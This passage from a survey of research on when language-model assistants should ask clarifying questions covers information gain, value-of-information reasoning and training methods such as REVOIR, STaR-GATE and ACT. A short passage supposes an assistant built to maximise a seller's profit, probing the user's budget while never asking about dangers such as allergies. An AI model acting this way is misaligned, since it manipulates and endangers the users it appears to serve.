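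Nobody watched the recommended films, and the model that played the user also rated them. The result therefore shows that BED-LLM is better at uncovering a written profile. A paragraph may not capture a real person's tastes, and the person's answers may not match it.

### Choosing the comparison first and the words afterwards

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested their system, OPEN, on people by having it learn which news articles each person would like to read. OPEN uses a language model to word the questions and a separate statistical model to estimate the user's preferences.

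OPEN begins by having GPT-4 list ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. The statistical model assumes that each reader gives every feature a weight, positive or negative. An article's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has, and the probability that the reader chooses article A over article B depends on the difference between their scores:

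P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 percent, and if A's score is 2 points higher, it is about 88 percent. OPEN represents its belief as a large set of imaginary readers, each with a full set of weights. At the start, these readers differ most on the features GPT-4 ranked as important.

Each question offers two options with two features each, such as science and politics versus sport and food. OPEN picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two sample articles. After the person chooses, OPEN gives more weight to imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice, then draws a new set of readers that resemble them.

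Handa and colleagues recruited 39 to 48 people for each version of the experiment. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers measured how much each system's predictions improved during the questioning, with more credit for early improvement. Tracking the belief outside the language model helped with both asking and predicting. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons written by GPT-4 alone, and given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did.

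The results don't show that comparisons are the best kind of question. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than any comparison, including OPEN's. A person answering in their own words can mention something that isn't among the ten features. OPEN still performed best overall, but only because its statistical model predicted so much better, and that model couldn't use open-ended answers.

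Participants also ranked the features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. People may not know how much they care about science compared with politics until they have to choose between two articles. This is a reason for an assistant to offer a few concrete menus rather than ask how important tradition is on a scale of one to ten.

### When the assistant's beliefs are wrong

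The accuracy of the expected information gain depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Language models tend to be overconfident, giving most of the probability to a few familiar possibilities. Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses from a model after two turns of 20 Questions and found that a few prominent people, such as Vincent van Gogh, dominated. An assistant this overconfident will rarely expect a question to be useful. If it is 99.9 percent sure that no guest has a nut allergy, the formula gives the allergy question an expected gain of about 0.01 bits, even if one guest in twenty has one.

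BED-LLM handles this by requiring a varied list of candidates and treating them all as equally likely. That prevents overconfidence but ignores what is known about what people usually want. A host who asks for dinner ideas is more likely to want roast chicken than suckling pig, and an assistant that gives them equal weight may waste a question ruling out suckling pig.

The user's real intent may also be missing from the list. Updating a belief only moves probability between the possibilities on the list, so an assistant that has considered only rice and potatoes will become more and more confident in one of them even if the host wants noodles. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a system for a household robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The system looks at two examples of how the owner has arranged the fridge, lists five rules the owner might be following,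 and asks the yes-or-no questions that best distinguish between them. It assumes one of the five rules is equivalent to the real one.

In 100 simulated tests, APRICOT found the right rule 58 times, with about two questions per test. A language model that handled the whole process by itself found it 39 times and asked many more questions. Of APRICOT's 42 failures, 11 happened because the real rule wasn't on the list. In another 15, either the model misjudged how an owner with a given rule would answer, or the simulated owner answered incorrectly. In 8 more, the model and the owner disagreed about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit.

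These errors can make extra questions harmful. Wang and colleagues found that asking too many questions lowered accuracy for the more complicated fridge rules, even though more answers should in theory help or at least do no harm. This was probably because each answer was another chance for a mistake.

BED-LLM is less likely to leave out the user's actual intent because it generates new candidates on every turn, but it is more vulnerable to mistaken answers. If a host says no to rice because they are thinking of rice pudding, BED-LLM will probably reject every rice dinner from then on, since it checks each new candidate against the whole conversation. An assistant for real users would need to detect when answers conflict and ask again.

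### When people can't or won't answer

The answer-based formula accounts for a host who is likely to answer at random, because a lot of uncertainty about the answer remains even when the intent is known, but this works only if the assistant realises that the host will struggle. Handa and colleagues showed how much such difficulty matters by giving one group OPEN's questions without GPT-4's wording. These participants saw lists of ones and zeros, with a key to the features, and had to work out what each option meant. Their answers were much less useful for predicting what people would read, even though the same calculation produced the comparisons. Both formulas also assume that the question doesn't change the intent, which may not be true if its wording pushes the host towards one answer.

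Other people understand the question but don't bother to answer it. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, studied this problem for surveys. They wanted to estimate what share of the public would choose each of seven products, using questions that show some of the products and ask people to pick one. A question with more options reveals more when people answer it, but more people skip it. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply the expected information gain by the probability of getting an answer:

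corrected gain = probability of an answer × expected information gain

They estimate this probability from how often people have answered earlier questions with the same number of options. The correction can change which question looks best. Suppose an assistant could ask the host to choose from 12 equally likely side dishes, which would gain 3.6 bits, or from three, which would gain 1.6 bits. If 30 percent of hosts would answer the long question and 90 percent the short one, the corrected gains are 1.1 and 1.4 bits, so the short question is better.

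Fukuda and Inoue compared the methods in a simulated survey of 100 questions. Choosing questions by plain information gain led to a larger final error than choosing them at random (0.0152 compared with 0.0130), presumably because it favoured long questions that the simulated public ignored. The corrected version reduced the error to 0.0119. The simulation shows how a method that is best in theory can lose its advantage when people are free not to answer. However, it covers only one case and the differences are fairly small, so it doesn't establish that plain information gain is generally worse than random choice.

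Zhao and colleagues point out that ranking ten options reveals more than naming a favourite but takes longer. They divide a question's expected gain by the time it takes to answer. They estimated these times by having people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answer different kinds of questions about hotels.

An assistant could use either adjustment, but it would also have to interpret unanswered questions. Fukuda and Inoue's method leaves the belief unchanged when someone doesn't answer. This makes sense for a survey if people skip questions only because of their length. In a conversation, a host who answers the question about allergies but ignores the one about napkins probably doesn't care about the napkins.

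## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the answer could lead the assistant to do something better, and if the improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. Expected information gain ignores both conditions, because it counts only how much the answer reduces uncertainty. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) instead measures information by how much it improves a decision. For a clarifying question, the *value of information* is

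value of information = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

The value of information is how much better the assistant can expect to do by asking a question before it acts than by acting now. To calculate it, the assistant works out the best action for each possible answer and how good that action would be, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the expected value of the best action it could take without asking. The assistant should ask only if the result is greater than the burden of asking.

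Suppose the right side dish is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0, and rice and potatoes are equally likely to be right. Choosing now earns 0.5 points on average and choosing after the user answers earns 1, so the question is worth 0.5 points.

Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance a guest has a nut allergy. The best main course contains nuts and is worth 10 points, or −100 if someone is allergic. A nut-free dish is worth 8 either way.

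| | No allergy (90%) | Allergy (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut dish | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Nut-free dish | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ask first, then choose | 10 | 8 | 9.8 |

If the assistant doesn't ask about the allergy, it should choose the nut-free dish, which is worth 8 points. Asking first is worth 9.8, so the question adds 1.8 points, even though its answer carries only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for the answer about the side dish. If each question uses up 1 point of the host's patience, only the allergy is worth asking about.

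The question is worth only 1.8 points, despite the possible loss of 100, because an assistant that couldn't ask would serve the nut-free dish anyway. Asking lets it serve the better dish when that is safe, but doesn't prevent an allergic reaction. The value would still be 1.8 if the reaction were scored ten times worse. The question is most valuable when the chance of an allergy is about 2 percent, where the two dishes have the same expected score. At 50 percent, where the answer gives the most information, the question is worth only 1 point. Below about 0.9 percent, its value is less than the penalty for asking, and the assistant should serve the nuts without asking. Many hosts would find that reckless, which suggests that −100 is too mild a score for a danger to someone's life.

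If asking a question imposes no burden, its value can't be negative, because the assistant can do what it would have done without the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this old result. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its belief correctly and that the question doesn't change what the host wants. A question has zero value if no answer would change what the assistant does, as with asking about the price of glucose syrup in Ask2Decide.

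### Finding out what a patient cares about

The dinner example assumes that the assistant already knows how much the host values each result, but doctors often don't know this about their patients. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses the value of information to decide what to ask a pregnant woman who is considering a test for Down's syndrome. The two tests then available both raised the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one was more accurate and could be done earlier. So the best choice depends on how the woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often used a single set of values for everyone, which had led to a recommendation of testing for all women over 35.

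A *utility* is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome, here from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The traditional way to find one is to offer a gamble. A doctor might ask whether a patient would take a hypothetical pill that cures a certain condition 90 percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death, then vary the percentage until the answer changes. Chajewska and colleagues write that people need training to answer such questions, that many still contradict themselves, and that different methods give different utilities for the same person. Their model of the pregnancy decision also has 108 outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one.

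Their method starts from the utilities of similar people, which give it a prior for the new patient. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the plan that is best on average, given the current belief about the patient's utilities.
2. Estimate how much worse this plan is likely to be than the one that would suit the patient best. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend the plan.
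3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the belief.

Each question is about one gamble on one outcome, and the next may be about a different outcome. The percentage in the gamble could take infinitely many values, but the method needs to check only a few. A question helps only if its two answers would favour different plans. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities are independent of one another, the most valuable question uses a percentage at which two plans are equally good.

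They tested the method on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, building the prior from four fifths of the women and questioning the rest. With the looser of two thresholds, it stopped after 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the age they assumed for the mother, and the recommended plan fell short of the woman's best plan by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to 0.015 or less. Some recommendations were still bad, with a worst loss of 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one.

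The questions were also fairly easy. The first one usually offered odds far from the point where the woman would have struggled to choose. But the answers came from the recorded utilities, so the test left out the hesitation and contradictions that make these questions difficult in practice.

### Questions that pay off later

Chajewska and colleagues value each question as if the assistant had to act immediately after the answer, which can make an assistant stop asking too early. Suppose the guests' favourite dish is equally likely to be a Spanish meat dish, a Spanish fish dish, an Italian meat dish or an Italian fish dish. Serving the favourite scores 10 points, serving one of the other three scores 0, and serving roast chicken scores 6 whatever the guests prefer. The assistant can ask "meat or fish?" and "Spanish or Italian?", and loses 1 point for each question it asks.

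Before any questions, roast chicken is the best choice, at 6 points. If the host answers "fish", two dishes remain, and a guess between them is worth 5 points, so chicken is still best and the first question alone is worth nothing. But after that answer, asking "Spanish or Italian?" is worth 4 points because it identifies the favourite. Asking both questions leads to a dinner worth 10 points, minus 2 for asking, which beats the chicken by 2. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask either. It could avoid this problem by asking "what do they like best?", provided the host can answer such an open question.

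Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole series of questions as one problem. A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of acting in steps when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utilities. At each step the system can ask a question, which has a cost and may receive a wrong answer, or make a decision, which ends the process. Leaving out a discount that Boutilier applies to later steps, the value of holding a belief is the larger of two quantities:

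value of deciding now = expected utility of the best decision

value of asking = −cost of the question + average value of the belief after each answer

The formula is recursive because the value after an answer may include the value of asking another question. It can therefore assign value to a question that is useful only as preparation for the next one.

Boutilier's example has seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. It can guess a pair or choose the seventh outcome, which has a guaranteed utility of about 0.75. The answer to one well-chosen question can narrow the possibilities to two pairs, but guessing between them is worth only about 0.73. A system that looks one question ahead therefore chooses the seventh outcome without asking anything. A system that considers whole sequences of questions asks several,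 with a penalty of 0.02 for each, and finds a pair worth about 0.95.

Boutilier's method needed more than three hours of preparation on a computer of the time for a problem with only four outcomes, and the results were approximate. The system sometimes asked repeatedly about something it already had the answer to, because it overestimated the value of asking again.

### Estimating the value with a language model

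Chajewska and Boutilier both needed a list of the possible outcomes and a statistical model of the user. A language model can supply rough substitutes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash propose questions and predict the replies, much as in BED-LLM, but also assign a probability to each possible intent. For each possible reply, the model estimates these probabilities again with the imagined exchange added to the conversation. The procedure then applies Howard's formula to each question, subtracts a fixed penalty, and asks the highest-scoring question if its score is positive. Like Chajewska's method, it looks only one question ahead.

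Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on four tasks:

- identifying one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, with 1 point for a correct answer
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, with 10 points for a correct answer
- choosing one of three flights for someone whose last five choices the model had seen
- buying a product from a simulated web shop after the researchers had removed details from the request

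They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Two games show how the stakes matter. In an animal-guessing game where each question deducted 0.05 points, the model using the procedure guessed correctly after 8 questions, at only 55 percent confidence. With a 90 percent confidence threshold, it kept asking until question 17. In the medical game, the model using the same threshold stopped at question 9 with the wrong disease, while the model using the procedure continued to question 13 and found the right one.

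The table shows results for Gemini on the two guessing games together. The score counts ten animal games for each diagnosis.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

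This comparison is demanding because the researchers chose the best alternative separately for each penalty on asking, whereas their own procedure needed no such tuning. The procedure's loss at the highest penalty is still a warning. If the model's estimates had been right, it would have done at least as well on average as never asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions.

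GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini with the same procedure, but its results were also mixed. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, always asking the maximum number scored slightly higher than the procedure on the guessing games (14.40 compared with 14.14). On flights, the procedure scored as well as always asking four questions, while asking 1.5 on average. In the web shop, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, never asking scored slightly higher than the procedure (0.54 compared with 0.52). Dong and colleagues report that their procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they appear to count small losses as ties. The procedure's main advantage is that developers don't have to find a new threshold for every task.

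### Asking first or being corrected later

Dong's procedure assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant acts, but a user can often correct a draft. Suppose the host loses 0.2 points by either answering a question about the side dish or correcting a wrong menu. Asking first is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Offering a menu with rice is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0.8 if the host has to correct it, or 0.9 on average, so the assistant should offer the menu. If the host notices only half of the wrong menus, and the unnoticed ones are worth 0, the average drops to 0.7 and the assistant should ask first.

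Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. It keeps a list of possible intents with weights and estimates two quantities at every turn:

value of acting = expected value of the result + expected gain from a correction − expected cost of the correction

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and the answer

The system asks a question when asking has a higher value than not asking. A language model proposes possible user intents, simulates the user's replies and scores the results, so the method needs no training. The system uses its own uncertainty to estimate the chance that the user will correct it. If its most likely intent has a probability of 70 percent, it assumes a 30 percent chance of a correction.

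The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A simulated user had one reading of each question in mind. In one version of the test, the conversation ended when the assistant gave an answer. In the other, the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The penalty for a message depended on how far it went over a word budget, so a larger budget left the assistant freer to ask questions.

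The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. "Information gain" is a version of REVOIR whose only objective is to reduce uncertainty. The turn counts in the right-hand columns include both questions and corrections.

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Correctness | Turns, with corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
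| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Model reasons and decides | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

The differences in correctness are small. Answering without asking scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer scored only 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR mainly saved the user effort. When the user could make corrections, it asked about half as many questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell at every budget except the smallest. The version based on information gain kept asking because greater certainty counted as progress, whether or not it improved the answer.

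Newer models didn't make this comparison by themselves. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked fewer questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer. Instead of asking which version the user meant, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from four versions. With some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, but the grading didn't penalise long answers. Covering every reading is often sensible for a factual question, but it doesn't work for planning a dinner, because the host can serve only one.

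REVOIR gained more on a simulated household task, in which an assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users, it satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked five times as many questions. Part of REVOIR's gain came from the examples, since it satisfied about 50 percent without them. That was roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

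No real users took part in either test, but nine people at the researchers' university read some of the conversations about factual questions and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected an answer. Real users may therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated one, which would lower the value of asking. When the simulated user was inattentive, brushing off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "just go with your best guess", REVOIR remained the most accurate method in the version without corrections.

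### How long an answer stays useful

An agent working through a long task can also ask in the middle. As it continues, it makes choices that are hard to undo, so an answer has fewer decisions left to improve. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on the missing information)

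If an agent spends 30 steps building a report by calendar quarter before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, the answer comes too late to save much of the work, because most of those steps depended on it. If the agent spent those steps opening files it needed either way, the answer is still almost as useful as it would have been at the start.

To measure this, Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and supplied it later in a message beginning with words such as "By the way". They used 84 incomplete tasks and up to four models from late 2025. The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two collections of tasks. "Goal" means the request was unclear about what to produce, and "source" means it left out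 where to find the data.

| When the information arrived | Tool use: goal | Tool use: source | Coding: goal | Coding: source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through was almost as good as having it in the request, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 percent. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent mark came after the first or second action. In practice, an agent should settle the goal before starting. Information about the source lost its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can search for the right data by itself.

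Gulati and colleagues conclude that a clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none, but their coding results contradict this. Learning the goal after 90 percent of the work still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. This may be because an agent can rewrite code late in the task. It may also be because some coding tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which would hide any effect of timing. Each figure in the table rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. A third collection, of office tasks, was too hard for the models to show a clear pattern.

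Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, about 22 percent of the agents' actions before the message were unnecessary when it came 90 percent of the way through the task, compared with none when it came 10 percent of the way through. This may overstate the waste, since it includes any step that the agent didn't take when it had complete instructions, even useful exploration.

In a separate trial on office tasks, the models could ask questions themselves, and their instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through and Claude's 50 percent. According to the tool-use results, that is too late for a question about the goal. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often and earlier than Claude, it succeeded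 in only 3 percent of sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude.

### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations need someone to decide what each outcome is worth. Dong and colleagues made a correct diagnosis in the medical game worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, and gave every wrong diagnosis the same score, although missing appendicitis is worse than missing constipation. REVOIR's household test counts every preference equally, so serving drinks first matters as much as using non-dairy milk, and a nut allergy would count no more than either.

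The formula can also be used to serve someone other than the user. Boutilier points out that a system could maximise its own utility, such as a seller's profit, and learn the user's preferences only to predict what the user will buy. Users might then have reason to conceal what they want. An assistant built this way might ask how much the host can spend but never about the nuts, and its questions would look much like those of an assistant that served the host.

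How much a question burdens the user is just as uncertain. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty and acknowledge that this is a simplification. REVOIR counts words, so longer questions get a larger penalty, but a short question can be painful or hard to answer. Chajewska and colleagues suggest a larger penalty for gambles that are close calls and a smaller one for a second question in a row about the same outcome. Neither of the 2026 systems based its penalties on measurements of real users. Zhao and colleagues measured how long people took to answer questions about hotels. Response time would be a starting point, though it doesn't capture the annoyance of being interrupted.

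Misjudging the stakes can reverse the decision about whether to ask. Suppose the assistant scores an allergic reaction at 0, the same as a wrong side dish. The nut dish then seems worth 9 points and the allergy question only 0.8, less than the 1 point lost by asking. The assistant serves the nuts without asking, and the true expected value of the dinner is −1. An assistant too confident that nobody has an allergy would do the same. If the assistant instead scores a reaction at −10,000, it will value the question at about 2 points even when the chance of an allergy is one in a thousand. That may be right for allergies, but an assistant that judged every risk this way would ask constantly.

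Language models' probabilities may be least reliable where the stakes are highest. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. Without trustworthy probabilities, an assistant can compare worst cases instead, as Ask2Decide does, but it still needs a measure of how bad each case would be.

Underestimating a danger is also harder to detect than overestimating it. Users will complain about an assistant that asks too often, but an assistant that considers an allergy very unlikely won't ask about it, so it won't get an answer that could correct its estimate before the meal. Developers could guard against this by making the assistant always ask about a short list of dangers, regardless of the calculation's result.

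## How can a model learn to ask from how conversations turn out?

Dong's procedure and REVOIR estimate a question's value during the conversation, by simulating replies before each turn. A developer can instead do this work during training. The model asks a simulated user questions, the conversation continues to its end, and training makes the model more likely to ask the questions that led to good results. The trained model can then ask questions without simulating replies first. Four methods from 2024 and 2025 take this approach, and they differ in how they define a good result.

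### Why labels on single replies favour guessing

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that assistants guess instead of asking because preference labels usually cover a single reply. The benefit of a clarifying question appears only two messages later, after the rater has finished. When they gave GPT-4 and Gemini a question containing the word "football", each model assumed one meaning and answered.

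Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). In UltraFeedback, a set of preference labels produced by a language model, 18.4 percent of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones. The researchers then trained a small model on these labels and compared it with human supporters in the same emotional-support conversations. The longer they trained the model, the less it agreed with the humans about when to clarify (a correlation of −0.78). Models trained on labels from people showed a similar decline, at least when the researchers counted clarifying questions together with follow-up questions and acknowledgements. Clarifying questions made up only about 3 percent of the humans' messages, so the evidence about them alone is limited.

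Language models that grade replies seem to have the same bias. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a model scored replies to underspecified requests out of 10. Clarifying questions averaged 6.9, and replies that covered several readings averaged 8.5. Replacing human raters with such a model will probably still produce an assistant that rarely asks.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

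Zhang and colleagues change what the label measures. They use short factual questions to which different people have given different answers, and treat each answer as a simulated user who meant the question that way. The labelling works as follows:

1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A user simulator replies to each clarifying question once for every user, knowing which answer that user expects.
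3. A separate model reads each exchange and gives a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who received the answer they expected. The direct answer is the same for everyone and scores the share of users who expected it.
5. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.

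Suppose six of ten simulated hosts want rice and four want potatoes. A rice menu gives six hosts what they want, while asking "rice or potatoes?" gives all ten what they want if the model uses the replies well. Asking about napkins leaves the model guessing, so it gets six right at most, and a tie goes to the menu. This tie rule is the only penalty for asking. If nine hosts wanted rice and one wanted potatoes, asking "rice or potatoes?" would still win ten to nine, even if the nine found the question tiresome.

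The labelled pairs then go into *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, a training method that needs no second model to predict scores. For each pair, it calculates

margin = log(new probability of the preferred reply / old probability) − log(new probability of the rejected reply / old probability)

where the old probabilities come from the model before this stage of training. If training has doubled the probability of the allergy question and halved that of the almond menu, the margin is log 4. DPO adjusts the model to widen the margin, and pushes hardest on pairs where it is small or negative.

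Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if the model's answers are mostly right and cover most of the answers that people expected.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, from copied examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
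| Always asks, with one-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with two-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in the labels, so looking one exchange ahead helps pick out useful questions. The comparison doesn't test whether one-turn labels favour guesses over questions, because it only ranked questions against each other.

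Asking also helped when the question was clear. Llama 3 scored 31.2 on unambiguous questions when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying can help a model find the right answer in general, but the simulator may be responsible for some of the gain. It had access to the expected answer, and although the researchers counted a reply as a failure if it contained that answer, a reply could still give clues that narrowed down the possibilities. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such clues.

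The models learned much less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose asked about 56 percent of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 if it had asked equally often at random. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 54 percent of the time, and random choices matched 52 percent of the time. The low agreement is partly by design, since the training discourages a question if the model can't use the reply, even when the request is ambiguous.

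### Copying the best of ten conversations

A request for a dinner menu has no short correct answer to check. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a method for open-ended requests like this that lets the model ask several questions. It uses three language models. The *questioner* is the model in training. The *role-player* answers its questions as a character whose written description the questioner can't see, such as June, who runs a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. The *oracle*, GPT-4, sees both the description and the request, and writes an ideal answer for that person.

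The data consist of 25,500 pairings of a request with a character. Two training sets each combine 250 requests with 50 characters, and a test set combines 50 new requests with 10 new characters. The requests are everyday ones, such as which wine goes best with steak. For each training pairing, the questioner holds ten conversations of up to three turns. Each conversation receives the score

score = log P(ideal answer, given the request and the conversation)

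with the probability taken from the original, untrained model. If the ideal menu has rice and no nuts, a conversation in which the host mentions Ana's allergy will make that menu more probable, and one about napkins won't. This resembles the logarithmic score behind expected information gain, applied to a whole answer instead of to the intent. Andukuri and colleagues keep the best of the ten conversations, fine-tune the original model on its questions, and repeat the process with the other training set.

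After two rounds of training, the model gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72 percent of the test tasks. With two other models as the role-player, the best results were 65 and 62 percent. These results may be lower because those role-players were less capable, but probably also because the questioner had adapted to the one it practised with.

The score is a rough measure. The probability of a long answer depends on its wording as well as its content, the problem BED-LLM avoids by using short answers. When Zhang and colleagues ranked clarifying questions by likelihood in a similar way, they got lower F1 scores than when they checked the final answers. The scores were 27.2 and 32.8 for Llama 2, but the gap was much smaller for Llama 3, at 35.9 and 36.5. Andukuri and colleagues also found that the score rose over the rounds even when the role-player answered as the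 wrong character. The score stayed much lower than with the right character, but some of the improvement evidently came from information that would suit almost anyone.

### Learning to use the answers

STaR-GATE's training examples include both questions and an answer to the request. When the answer was left out, the questioner lost its ability to answer and kept asking questions, and its win rate fell with each round of training.

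Including the oracle's ideal answer in the training data taught the model to make things up. GPT-4 writes that answer from the character's full description, so the answer contains details that never came up in the conversation. For example, a model might learn to produce a nut-free menu "because of Ana's allergy" when nobody has mentioned Ana. Models trained this way did no better than the original. Andukuri and colleagues therefore have the questioner write its own answer after each winning conversation and train it on that answer instead, so that it practises answering from what the user said.

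This part of the training appears to matter a lot. In another test, the trained model asked the questions and the original model wrote the answers. The win rate reached only 57 percent after two rounds and fell back to 50 after the third. The better questions were only of limited help to a model that hadn't learned to use the replies.

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap using PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about companies' financial tables. Two small models almost never asked about ambiguous requests before fine-tuning, but did so 68 and 71 percent of the time afterwards. When they asked, their final answers were right only 28 and 18 percent of the time. Some of these answers were wrong because the model had asked about the wrong detail and the simulated user gave no useful reply.

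### Asking and answering at the same point

STaR-GATE trains the model only to imitate its best conversations. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) object that this never penalises irrelevant questions, and they use DPO to train the model to prefer the best of the ten conversations to the worst. ACT, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Learning to Clarify*, contrasts asking with answering at one point in a conversation, rather than contrasting whole conversations.

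ACT starts from conversations in which people have labelled each of the assistant's turns as a clarifying question or an answer. The original turn becomes the preferred reply, and a language model writes a rejected reply of the other type. For example, a user asks "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?", and the company's table gives $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. If the labelled turn asks which year the user means, the rejected reply gives a figure without asking.

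During training, the model also writes its own reply. If its choice to ask or answer doesn't match the label, its reply becomes the new rejected example. If the choice matches, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole continuation becomes the new preferred example if that answer is good and the new rejected example if it is bad. A continuation can therefore be rejected even when the model asked at the right moment, because it asked about the wrong thing or misused the user's response.

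The method is meant for developers who have few conversations to train on. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

| Training conversations | Choosing to ask or answer: fine-tuning | ACT | Answers after asking: fine-tuning | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 82.2 | 43.5 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 49.9 | 57.4 |
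| 250 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

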